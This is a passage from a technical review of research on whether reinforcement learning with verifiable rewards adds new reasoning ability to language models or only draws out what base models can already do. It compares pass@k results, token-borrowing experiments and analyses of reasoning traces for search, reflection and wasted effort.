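Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison on a large scale. For mathematics, they compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to versions that other teams had trained by RLVR. The benchmarks ranged from grade-school word problems (GSM8K) to the AIME 2024 contest, and the models generated up to 1,024 answers per problem. They also tested models on coding and on problems with images.

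The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models caught up and then passed them with k in the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark that includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

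To see how the gap develops, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. On held-out competition problems from Omni-MATH, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1% after 150 steps and 28.3% after 450, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3% and then 63.9%. The drop after 150 steps is too small to mean much, and some of the other algorithms they tried were slightly above the base model at that point. The elicitation view fits both this early near-tie at large k and the clear loss that comes with further training.

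Distillation, unlike RLVR, raised pass@k at every k tested. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces scored well above its base model throughout. Pass@k can therefore detect new abilities when a model acquires them, so the lack of a gain from RLVR is stronger evidence that RLVR did not add any.

Yue and colleagues also argue that the trained model's reasoning paths were already in the base model's repertoire. Their evidence is perplexity, a measure of how surprising a model finds a text:

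$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_T}\right)^{1/T}$$

Perplexity is $\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right)$, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the text and $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to token $t$. On two AIME problems, the trained model's answers had about the same perplexity under the base model as the more typical of the base model's own answers. But perplexity averages over all tokens, so it can hide a few very unlikely ones. Suppose the base model gives ten tokens in a 1,000-token answer a probability of 1% each and is certain of the rest. The perplexity is only 1.05, yet the base model would write that answer about once in 10²⁰ attempts. Low perplexity shows that the base model gives most of the tokens high probability, but the few unlikely tokens may include the decisions that lead to the solution.

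### Whether the right answers were luck

An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of finding the correct answer within 1,024 tries. Real models don't guess uniformly, but a base model's pass@k score at large k could still include many correct answers reached by bad reasoning.

Yue and colleagues checked the base model's chains of thought by hand. Among the hardest GSM8K problems that the model could solve, 24 of 25 had at least one sound chain. In a filtered set of AIME problems, 5 of 6 did, after the researchers set aside an ambiguous case. On coding problems, where a program has to pass a set of tests and lucky guesses are very unlikely, the curves were similar to those for mathematics.

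But one of the chains printed as correct contains two arithmetic errors. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of a ring, golf clubs, a spade and a bag of candy hearts. The base model's first attempt gives a negative number, so it writes that a count can't be negative and starts again. The second attempt ends in the false equation 900 = 1924, and the model switches to a different approach. The third gives 73, which is the right answer, but the model added the four groups to 1,924 instead of 2,024 and then subtracted 805 instead of 905. The base model wrote this search-like text without reinforcement learning, and its checks caught real failures, but it reached the right answer only because the two errors cancelled.

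In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) replied mainly that a model can reach a correct answer by luck. Their metric, CoT-Pass@K, counts an answer only if it is correct and another language model also approves the reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RLVR-trained version of it. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead on the stricter metric on AIME 2024 and 2025, up to K = 1,024. The advantage was much less apparent on easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva.

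Wen and colleagues also offer a proof that GRPO makes correct chains steadily more common, but it doesn't hold in general. It assumes only that a correct chain is more likely than an incorrect one to reach the right answer. In the two-digit example from Barzilai and colleagues, the correct chain always succeeds, so the assumption holds, yet a model that starts with a 20% chance of writing 1 still unlearns the correct chain. The correct chain has a positive advantage, but so does the wrong chain, which is far more common.

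Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested the metric in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* by planting errors in 720 correct solutions. The grader that Wen and colleagues used approved 90% of the untouched solutions, 92% of those with a wrong number in the middle, and 71% of those with a wrong final answer. Two larger graders rejected most of the wrong final answers, but they also missed the wrong numbers in the middle. On newer models, the difference between pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 averaged 4.1 points, down from 19.7 on the Qwen2.5 generation. Lucky answers surely inflate pass@k to some extent, but this metric can't show by how much.

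### Whether training can reach new problems

Another reply is that the runs in these comparisons were too short. The best-known case is *ProRL* (2025), which claims in its full title that prolonged reinforcement learning expands a model's reasoning boundary. According to Wen and colleagues, it found new reasoning patterns after longer training on more varied tasks, but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k. As Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026) point out in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, *ProRL* began with a model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, so its results provide little evidence about what rewards can draw from a plain base model.

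More training on the same problems seems to reduce coverage. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through its training set. Between the fifth pass and the last, pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Their explanation is that most of the training goes to problems the model can already solve. If one of eight sampled answers is right, the success rate is roughly 1/8, so pass@256 is about 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can't raise it, but still narrows the range of answers the model gives. Pass@256 has room to improve only on problems with no success in eight tries, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every answer fails.

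Chen and colleagues gave wrong answers a fixed penalty and trained only on problems with no successful attempts. This makes failed approaches less likely and so makes untried ones more likely. On the harder benchmarks, pass@256 rose above the base model's. They also found two changes during ordinary RLVR that the average did not show. The model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

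This weakens the inference from a falling average, but it is only modest evidence of new ability. A problem that the base model solves once in 500 tries has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256, so a problem labeled "unsolvable" may just be one the model rarely solves. A refined version of the method raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30. On the other three benchmarks, it scored within half a point of the base model.

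Other results from 2026 mostly favor elicitation. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got right only after training and found that the base model solved all of them within 64 tries. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) found that GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems its base model could solve and gained 5.4% new ones. Two runs of the same base model would differ on some borderline problems, so part of this turnover may be chance. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that the pass@k curves cross for Qwen3-14B. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found no crossing for OLMo-2-1B, whose pass@256 rose after training. They still conclude that the base model already had the knowledge, partly because its coverage was so high and partly because of evidence from inside the network.

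The table sets these cases beside those of Yue and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues. Scores are percentages before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model and test | pass@1 | pass@k at the largest k | Base model catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Omni-MATH, 450 steps | 10.2 → 28.3 | 69.1 → 63.9 (k = 256) | by k = 256 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 64.5 → 77.5 | 96.2 → 93.0 (k = 256) | between 4 and 8 |
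| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025 | 7.4 → 10.8 | 53.3 → 46.7 (k = 256) | between 8 and 16 |
| Qwen3-14B | up 2.1 points | 66.7 → 63.3 (k = 64) | between 16 and 64 |
| OLMo-2-1B, GSM8K | 58.0 → 61.3 | 94.5 → 96.9 (k = 256) | not by 256 |

The Qwen3-14B scores match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so that crossing may rest on a single problem.

The strongest counterexamples come from tasks on which the base model almost never succeeds. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that RLVR without outside exploration can only reweight what the base model already samples. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) shows one way around this limit. It used a family of program-writing puzzles that Qwen3-4B-Instruct did not solve in any sampled attempt. Training first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, which raised the success rate to just under 1%, and then rewarded only complete solutions.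 The success rate barely changed for about 450 steps, then rose sharply and ended nearly 100 percentage points above the starting model's.

That seems like more than a small shift in how often the model used a skill it already had. However, the partial credit provided information that an outcome reward doesn't, and a model may be able to assemble a new program from operations it already knew.

Examples from a stronger model can serve the same purpose. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested five models in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points. When they ran three rounds, each adding a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near the limit of the model's ability, average pass@256 finished 9.8 points above the base models'. Distillation also extends coverage, so part of this gain is due to the teacher.

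The order of training may matter too. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning straight from a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model had first imitated solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning raised only pass@1. But many of the base models in Yue and colleagues' comparison needed more than 32 samples to catch up with their RL-trained versions.

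### Borrowing one token in 25

pass@k treats each answer as a unit, so it can't show where the trained model does something different. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the place by letting a base model borrow individual tokens from its trained version. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested both models on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 answers each and a limit of 8,192 tokens. Training had raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32%.

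In this procedure, both models predict the next token from the text so far. If their top choices match, the base model samples a token as usual. If they differ, the program uses the trained model's top choice instead. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but pass@1 rose to 18.44%, which recovers 90.5% of the gain. On the easier MATH-500, the method recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models, one from the Llama family.

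| Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 30.00% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35.00% |
| The same, with the base model's own top choice at disagreements | 14.74% | 36.67% |
| Trained model's top choice at disagreements | 18.44% | 43.33% |
| Base model with "Wait" inserted by a rule | 4.48% | 20.83% |
| Trained model | 19.32% | 40.00% |

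The trained model nearly always begins "Alright, I have this problem". Just making the base model start with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain, plausibly because the word leads into text in which people work through problems at length. The word can't have taught the model any mathematics, so at least this part of the gain is elicitation.

The later choices added another 5.2 points. Using the base model's own top choice at the same positions gave less than a third of that benefit, so the gain did not come only from choosing more cautiously. Sharpening the base model's probabilities throughout, with a sampling method that favors its already likely answers, raised pass@1 by about 2 points on MATH-500 but gave no consistent gain on AIME.

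The trained model also writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model. Zhang and colleagues tried to imitate this with fixed rules. One rule inserted "Wait" whenever the base model began a new section right after a formula, and accuracy fell by more than half. Another inserted it whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens, and all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong. A reflective word helps only in the right place, which is consistent with the mixed results of spontaneous changes of approach in training checkpoints.

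These answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so four percent means the trained model chose about 250 tokens in each. Each choice also changed the base model's later input. The answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's own.

In a larger run, the borrowing method solved 67.5% of the problems at k = 256, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Choosing one model or the other for each whole answer, in proportions that gave the same pass@1, reached only 61.45%. So the trained model's decisions are more useful than its own pass@256 suggests. The trained model has lost variety, and the borrowing method keeps some of the base model's. The lead over the base model is less certain than the lead over the trained model, because the 95% interval for the former just includes zero. The method also runs two models at every step, so it uses more computation for the same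 number of attempts.

### What a few decisions could be

A model that had learned to control a search would differ from its base model in only a small share of tokens, because a search depends on few choices. Reinforcement learning may therefore have had a large effect even if it changed only one choice in 25. In the Countdown trace, once the solver has written "22 − 11 =", only one number can correctly follow. The choices that make the line a search are which numbers to combine, whether to write "no" after 7 and 29, and whether to return to 11, 22 and 18. If a good searcher made those choices and a weaker model did the arithmetic, the weaker model would write most of the text and the pair would still search well.

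The elicitation view predicts the same thing. The base model may already be able to check a result or switch methods, and need only a cue for when to do so. In one successful answer reported by Zhang and colleagues, the base model added 404 and 405 to get 809. The trained model then supplied the single word "Wait", and the base model went on to check whether anything had been counted twice.

Knowing when to reflect is a large part of searching, so the two views overlap here. They differ over whether the choice responds to what the trace has found. An experimenter could test this by altering the result just before one of these decisions. If the trained model's choice changed and the base model's did not, that would show that training had added an evaluation. If both models responded in the same way and differed only in how readily they acted, elicitation would be the better description. Zhang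 and colleagues did not run this test. They propose keeping only the reflective words, at the positions the trained model picks, and comparing them with a rule that inserts the same number.

It is also unclear how many of the borrowed tokens are decisions. In 38 correct answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, about 75% of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and about 2% were openings and pauses such as "Wait". Some of the rewordings may influence how the solution proceeds, but many may have no effect.

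### Removing wrong paths and adding right ones

Matsutani and colleagues compared the two main training methods by counting how many different ways a model tries to solve a problem. They drew 256 answers per problem from released models, grouped answers with similar wording, and counted the groups that ended in right and wrong answers. These are the averages per problem for models with 1.5 billion parameters:

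| Model | AIME 2024, right paths | AIME 2024, wrong paths | AIME 2025, right paths | AIME 2025, wrong paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4.4 | 88.2 | 4.4 | 97.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.3 | 46.1 | 2.3 | 41.1 |
| After fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's traces | 22.2 | 82.2 | 14.4 | 67.2 |
| After fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 22.5 | 22.6 | 7.0 | 16.5 |

Reinforcement learning mostly removed wrong paths, along with some right ones, while supervised fine-tuning added right ones. This would explain why pass@1 rises after RLVR and why the base model catches up at large k. The last row is the *ProRL* model. Even its long training did not clearly increase the number of right paths over its starting point on AIME 2024, and it roughly halved that number on AIME 2025.

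The counts need careful interpretation because a model that gives fewer wrong answers will usually have fewer groups of them, whatever else has changed. Similar wording is also only a rough sign of a similar method.

Matsutani and colleagues built a graph of each model's reasoning. They split the answers into sentences, grouped the sentences by meaning into 2,000 clusters, and linked each cluster to the ones that followed it. In every model, a few clusters got most of the visits, and visits to the rest fell off roughly exponentially. Reinforcement learning made this decline about 2.5 times as steep, concentrating the reasoning in a few hub steps. Fine-tuning made it about a third as steep, spreading the reasoning over many more steps.

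Both methods also produced more loops, in which an answer returns to a kind of sentence it has already used. Either backtracking or repetition could produce these loops. A cluster groups sentences with similar meanings and does not record the state of the problem, so returning to an earlier equation with a new idea looks the same in the graph as repeating the same algebra.

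## What published reasoning traces contain

Telling a new idea from a repeated one requires reading the trace itself. Researchers have examined thousands of traces, usually with another language model doing most of the reading.

### Whose traces can be read

Open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 show their whole chain of thought, while leading proprietary models return summaries, as o1 did. In April 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) noted that Google's Gemini 2.5 made its chains available, but by December *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. Most findings therefore concern models weaker than the best available at the time, and all the models below date from 2024 or 2025.

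Even a complete trace partly reflects the developer's choices. R1 was trained to imitate examples that included R1-Zero's own reasoning, which people had filtered and corrected. Marjanović and colleagues warn that R1's human-like habits may come largely from this editing. They also found that Qwen3 reasons much like R1, while gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, reasons very differently.

### Systematic search and wandering

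*Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) sets three conditions for systematic exploration. The trace must be *valid*, meaning that every step obeys the rules of the problem, and *effective*, meaning that it reaches at least one solution. Every state in it must also be *necessary*, either to reach a solution or to rule out a dead end. The failed branch in the Countdown example is necessary, but a second attempt at 22 − 11 would not be.

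To check traces by program, Lu and colleagues chose eight tasks with standard solutions and told the models how to write down each step. One was the Game of 24, which is Countdown with four numbers and a target of 24. They found eight kinds of failure:

| Group | Failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid exploration | Leaving the problem's bounds | Counting letters at positions beyond the end of a string |
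| | Skipping part of the space | Listing only some of the possible orderings of a list |
| | Backtracking to the wrong place | Returning to the wrong branch, so that some orderings repeat and others go missing |
| Unnecessary exploration | Revisiting a state | Trying 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 again and again in the Game of 24 |
| | Endless loop | Going back and forth between two ideas 90 times, until the tokens ran out |
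| Evaluation error | Using an outdated state | Grouping points that already belong to another group |
| | Miscalculating | Getting the division of a large number wrong |
| | Conclusion that doesn't fit the trace | Recalling only a few of many attempts when asked to list them |

Arithmetic errors are weak evidence about whether a model searches, since a model can search carefully and still divide incorrectly. Revisits, loops and backtracking errors fail the structure test, but a model that revisits earlier steps can still solve the problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept returning to 19 but eventually found 8 × (13 − 12 + 2) = 24.

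Lu and colleagues argue that small lapses become costly as problems get deeper. Suppose a solution lies at the end of d two-way decisions, and m of the possible endings are solutions. If the searcher keeps the branch it needs with probability q at each point, they give its chance of finding at least one solution as

$$p = 1 - \left(1 - q^{\,d-1}\right)^m$$

A searcher that misses one branch in ten has q = 0.9, which gives these chances of success:

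| Decisions in a row | One solution | Ten solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 39% | 99% |
| 20 | 14% | 77% |
| 50 | 0.6% | 6% |

With ten solutions available, the careless searcher solves almost all problems up to ten decisions deep, so a benchmark of such problems would not reveal its weakness. At 50 decisions, it nearly always fails.

The formula treats the solutions as independent, but a searcher that drops an early branch loses every solution on it. It also assumes enough time to search the whole tree, which no solver has when 50 decisions lead to about 10¹⁵ endings. On large problems, choosing well which branch to try first matters more than never missing a branch, and the formula leaves this out.

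Lu and colleagues asked six models, including R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, to list every distinct ordering of a list with repeated items. All six found a smaller share of the orderings as the number of possible orderings grew, and the smaller models declined sooner. The task is a fair test of whether a model can keep track of what it has listed, but it does not require judging which candidates are promising. The three smallest models also had a limit of 32,768 tokens, which may explain some of their decline.

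A solver who double-checks a sum breaks the third condition, and one who forgets a branch may still generate candidates, test them and use the results. "Wandering" is therefore a criticism of how well these models search, not evidence that they aren't searching.

### Drawing a trace as a tree

Zeng and colleagues turn a model's reasoning trace into a tree to describe how the model moves through a problem. Each point in the tree is a partial solution, connected to the partial solution it builds on. They record the order in which the model visits the points and label each move as calculation, verification or backtracking. They call the moves jumps because the model can go straight from a failed attempt to any earlier point.

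The Countdown trace contains three attempts: 18 − 11 = 7, 18 + 11 = 29 and 18 − 2 = 16. In the tree, getting from the first to the second takes two steps, up to the state they share and down again. Getting from the second to the third takes four, because the solver has to go back to 11, 22 and 18. The average, 3, is the *jump distance*, and a larger value means that successive attempts have less in common. The *success rate* is 1/3, since one attempt in three is right. The other measures are:

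- the number of different attempts
- the share of moves that are checks
- the share of attempts made after the first right one, called overthinking
- the share of traces that work out the same attempt twice, called forgetting

Gemini 2.5 Pro drew the trees from the reasoning traces, and human judges accepted about 80% of its trees for MATH-500. On the Game of 24, its trees closely matched the known trees, but Gemini had also written the traces used in that test, so they were probably easier to read than real traces.

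Two models with similar scores can reach their answers differently. R1 and xAI's Grok 3 Mini Beta were the most accurate of the five models compared. R1 made more attempts and longer jumps, while a larger share of Grok's attempts were right. Asked to make 24 from 3, 11, 11 and 12, Grok went directly to (3 − 11/11) × 12 = 24 and checked it. R1 first tried other routes, including 11 + 11 + 12/3 = 26. All five models showed some overthinking and forgetting.

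Claude 3.7 Sonnet explored and checked the least, but Zeng and colleagues had limited it to 1,048 tokens. It solved every Game of 24 problem when given 10,000 tokens, so its low scores are probably due more to the limit than to the model.

Zeng and colleagues compared the reasoning models R1 and QwQ-32B with their ordinary counterparts, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B. In the Game of 24, each reasoning model was about as likely as its counterpart to get any one attempt right, but it solved more problems because it made more attempts, and more varied ones, within one answer. Extra attempts help only if the model can recognize the one that worked, which is easy when the test is whether an expression equals 24. This looks like search, with training adding a larger and more varied set of attempts rather than better guesses. The result is consistent with the finding that reinforcement learning narrows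 the range of answers across many samples, since a model can explore more within each answer while its answers become more alike.

The benefit of broad exploration also depends on the task. Zeng and colleagues had models answer each Game of 24 problem three times and kept the answer whose trace had the longest jumps. QwQ-32B solved 82% of the problems this way, compared with 76% when they kept the most common answer. Voting is a weak baseline here because correct answers can be written as different expressions, which splits the vote. On small Sudoku puzzles, choosing the trace with the shortest jumps worked better, raising Grok's score from 91% to 96%. During reinforcement learning, jumps grew longer in a small model trained on the Game of 24 and shorter in a larger one trained on mathematics, so training seems to move each model toward the jump length its task rewards.

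### Going over the same ground

Marjanović and colleagues divided 400 of R1's traces into stages, using GPT-4o to apply their labels and then checking the results. R1 typically restates the problem, works through to a first answer, and then reconsiders that answer in a series of cycles before giving a final answer. The first pass is usually the longest. Some later cycles try a new approach, more often early in the series. Others start a new approach and drop it, or return to an idea R1 has already examined, which the researchers call rumination.

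In one problem, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white, and the task is to find the total. R1 gets 3. Its trace then includes three checks of whether "half that much" could refer to something else, and each one gives 3 again.

A harder problem is to count the ways eight people can sit around a table if Pierre, Rosa and Thomas want to sit together. R1 treats the three as one block and gets 5! × 3! = 720, which is correct. Then it fixes Pierre's seat, puts the other two on either side of him, and gets 240. This count omits the 480 seatings with Pierre at one end of the trio. R1's trace mentions that the two results disagree but doesn't explain why. R1 gets 240 again in the 13th cycle and a third result, 480, in the 20th.

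R1's evaluation here was real but limited. It compared two results, detected a conflict and kept working because of it. It did not find the cause, so the later cycles could not resolve the conflict.

Forgetting probably explains only part of such repetition. In another test, Marjanović and colleagues asked R1 to choose a historical fact, solve ten AIME problems and then restate the fact. When R1 gave a fact first, as instructed, it recalled the fact nearly 85% of the time.

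In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation. They had models guess the answer to each question 64 times without reasoning. On one AIME problem, R1 guessed around 20, then worked out the correct answer, 211, but kept reconsidering. Across three models and several tasks, traces were at least 21% longer in the half of cases where the guesses were further from the reasoned answer. The time taken to reach a first answer was about the same in both halves, so the extra length does not seem to come from harder questions. On this account, a "wait" after a correct answer can be a response to a real conflict with a guess that never appears in the text. But the guesses are poor evidence of the right answer, since the most common one was right for at most 3.3% of AIME 2024 problems.

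Beyond a certain length, longer traces are also less often right. Marjanović and colleagues had R1 answer each AIME 2024 problem 50 times and sorted the answers by length. On many problems, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then fell. The pattern was the same when R1 multiplied numbers of 7 to 11 digits. R1 was always right with numbers of up to 6 digits and almost always wrong with numbers of more than 12, regardless of trace length.

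This does not show that extra thinking does harm, since a chain may be long because the model went wrong early and never recovered. Marjanović and colleagues say their result is not evidence against using more compute on hard problems. They also saw a worse failure, in which R1 found the right answer, wrongly rejected it and gave a different one.

### Checking after the first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often reasoning models change an answer when they reconsider it. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model marked every line that gave a candidate answer, and human judges agreed with 94% of the marks they checked. Kang and colleagues call everything after the first candidate *reflection*, and they classify each stretch between one candidate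 and the next by whether the answer changed.

More than 90% of the stretches of reflection confirmed the earlier answer, right or wrong, and usually under 2% corrected a wrong one. The paper reports that reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The table shows averages over the five problem sets. Its last column, calculated from the two accuracy columns, is the net share of wrong first answers that the models corrected.

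| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Tokens to first answer | Tokens after | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 6,149 | 1,259 | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 5,061 | 894 | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 7,900 | 2,633 | 8% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 8,692 | 2,240 | 11% |
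| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 7,189 | 3,114 | 14% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 3,763 | 1,005 | 15% |
| Magistral-Small-2506 | 82.0% | 85.0% | 9,465 | 6,477 | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 7,918 | 3,305 | 19% |

(These averages put reflection at about 15% to 41% of the tokens, somewhat below the published range.)

Reflection looks more useful in the last column than in the 2% figure. Most first answers are right, and checking a right answer can at best confirm it. A model that corrects one wrong answer in six benefits from its checks, though they use many tokens. The benefit also varies with the problems. On Olympiad Bench, a large set of competition problems, reflection added 3.4 to 8.6 points, while on AIME 2024 its effect ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 2.1.

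The models also don't check their answers more on harder problems. Qwen3-8B gave about seven candidate answers per problem on MATH-500 and about four on AIME, which is harder.

Kang and colleagues then asked why models learn so much from long traces if the later parts rarely change the answer. They took traces that reached the right answer more than six times and cut them after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, which gave six training sets of 28 million tokens each. The set with the shortest traces covered 6,754 problems, and the set with the longest covered 3,405. Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary models on each set.

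Models trained on the longest version of Qwen3-8B's traces were 4.05 points more accurate than models trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points and later corrections for only 0.3. With R1's traces, the gain was 3.8 points, of which corrections accounted for 1.15. Training on repeated checks therefore mostly improved the models' first answers. Kang and colleagues suggest that this is because longer traces show several ways to solve each problem, but they did not test this directly.

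They also varied the share of training traces that contained a successful correction, from none to all. This made almost no difference to accuracy or to how often the trained models fixed a wrong answer. Similarly, in two models they compared before and after reinforcement learning, first answers improved by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while reflection added only 0.1 and 0.3.

### The search before the first answer

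The definition of reflection excludes backtracking before the model proposes an answer. In the Countdown trace, 7 and 29 are failed moves, not proposed answers, so this method would probably record a correct first try with no reflection, even though the line contains a complete search.

On hard problems, most of the text falls in this uncounted part, before the first answer. DeepSeek-R1-0528 wrote about 9,200 tokens before its first answer on AIME 2024 and 3,450 after it. A "first try" of 9,200 tokens can include many abandoned approaches. This also makes the gains from reinforcement learning ambiguous, because first answers could improve through better initial ideas or through a better search before the answer.

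The objection seriously weakens any claim that these models don't correct themselves, but it doesn't apply to the text after the first answer, much of which still fits the surface view. *ReJump* partly fills the gap, because its trees include incomplete and abandoned attempts. It found more attempts in reasoning models than in ordinary ones, but its clearest evidence comes from the Game of 24, where trial and error is the natural method.

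### Leaving too early and starting badly

Lu and colleagues also saw models drop a promising idea halfway, but could not define this precisely enough to measure it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, tried to measure it by having a language model split the traces of R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview wherever the approach really changed. On AIME 2024, wrong answers contained 418% more switches and 225% more tokens than right ones. *SmartSwitch* (2025) likewise found hasty switching more common on harder problems and in wrong answers.

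Frequent switching between lines of thought could mean that a model hasn't found a workable one. To check this, Wang and colleagues gave two other models the correct answer and had them judge whether each abandoned line could have led to it. Over 70% of the wrong answers contained at least one line that the judges considered correct. In one trace, QwQ-32B-Preview began a geometry problem with a workable idea in its first 411 tokens, then wrote about 7,270 more, moved through 25 lines of thought and ended with a guess.

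Judging errors could account for much of that figure. When Wang and colleagues tested their judges, the judges correctly rejected only 81.8% of bad lines. If their mistakes were independent, a trace with six bad lines would have a 70% chance of containing at least one that they approved (1 − 0.818⁶). Mistakes on the same problem probably aren't independent, so 70% is only a rough estimate.

Better evidence comes from making models less likely to switch approaches. Wang and colleagues lowered each model's score for words such as "alternatively" by 3 during the first 600 tokens of each line of thought, which cuts the odds of such a word to about a twentieth of what they were. QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 38.3% to 44.1%, so at least some of its switches had been premature. R1's accuracy rose only from 73.8% to 74.8%, while its switching words fell from 13.8 per answer to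 5.7. More than half of those words seem to have been unnecessary, unless R1 switched approaches without using them.

The same models abandon good ideas too soon and re-examine settled ones for too long. Both behaviours would follow if the models were much better at producing ideas than at judging them.

A model that judges its own work poorly should also have trouble recovering from a bad start. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 traces for each of 60 AIME problems from two models. They counted everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step and made the model answer from that step alone. When this early answer was wrong, the complete trace's final answer was right much less often, by 40% on average for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. The correlation between the early and final answers was 0.60.

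Part of this is unsurprising, since a first step can run for most of a solution and an early answer can be wrong simply because the work is unfinished. Difficulty matters too, although the drop also appeared when Liao and colleagues grouped the problems by how often the model solved them. More tellingly, the model wrote a similar number of further tokens whether or not the first step was already enough for the right answer. A search with a good stopping rule would have ended much sooner in the cases where it was enough.

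## Whether the written search decides the answer

A trace can contain every part of a search and still have no influence on the answer. In the Countdown example, the model may have found the solution at once and written the failed attempts only because it had learned to produce such text. A model may also evaluate an option properly and then, thousands of tokens later, choose without using that evaluation.

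Researchers test this either by working out which option the written evaluations favor and checking whether the model picks it, or by editing the trace and having the model answer again. The first method needs a task where a program can score every option in the trace, so it suits board games.

### Search trees from a board game

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, had language models play four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a four-by-nine board, and the first to line up four wins. The game is probably much rarer in training data than chess, so models can rely less on remembered positions.

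Each of the 27 models played every other model four times, for 1,404 games in all. Thirteen of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, return only summaries of their reasoning, so the analysis covers the 9,696 complete traces from the other 14. The 14 include gpt-oss-120b twice, at two effort settings.

GPT-5 turned each trace into a tree. The top level holds the moves the model considered, the next holds the replies it considered, and the lower levels keep alternating between the two. A person also transcribed 140 traces by hand, and GPT-5's tree matched exactly in 75% of them, with a typical mismatch of one move. GPT-5 found 97% of the moves at the first level but 84% at the fourth, so the trees are less reliable at deeper levels.

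Models that wrote larger trees won more games. With the same weights, gpt-oss-120b also wrote larger trees and won more often at high effort than at medium. Chen and colleagues take this as causal evidence that search improves play, but the higher setting also gives the model more room for other kinds of reasoning.

Win rate seems to depend on how many first moves a model considers (breadth), not how far ahead it looks (depth). When the researchers predicted win rates from both, breadth was a clear predictor (p = 0.0025) and depth was not (p = 0.82). With only 14 data points, and with breadth and depth rising together, this analysis could have missed a modest effect of depth. The models also didn't look far ahead. On average, a model's longest line reached 1.78 moves ahead, counting both players' moves, and no model averaged more than 3.5. Estimates for human players are 4 to 6, but those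 come from fitting a model to people's moves, not from anything they wrote down.

### Four rules for choosing a move

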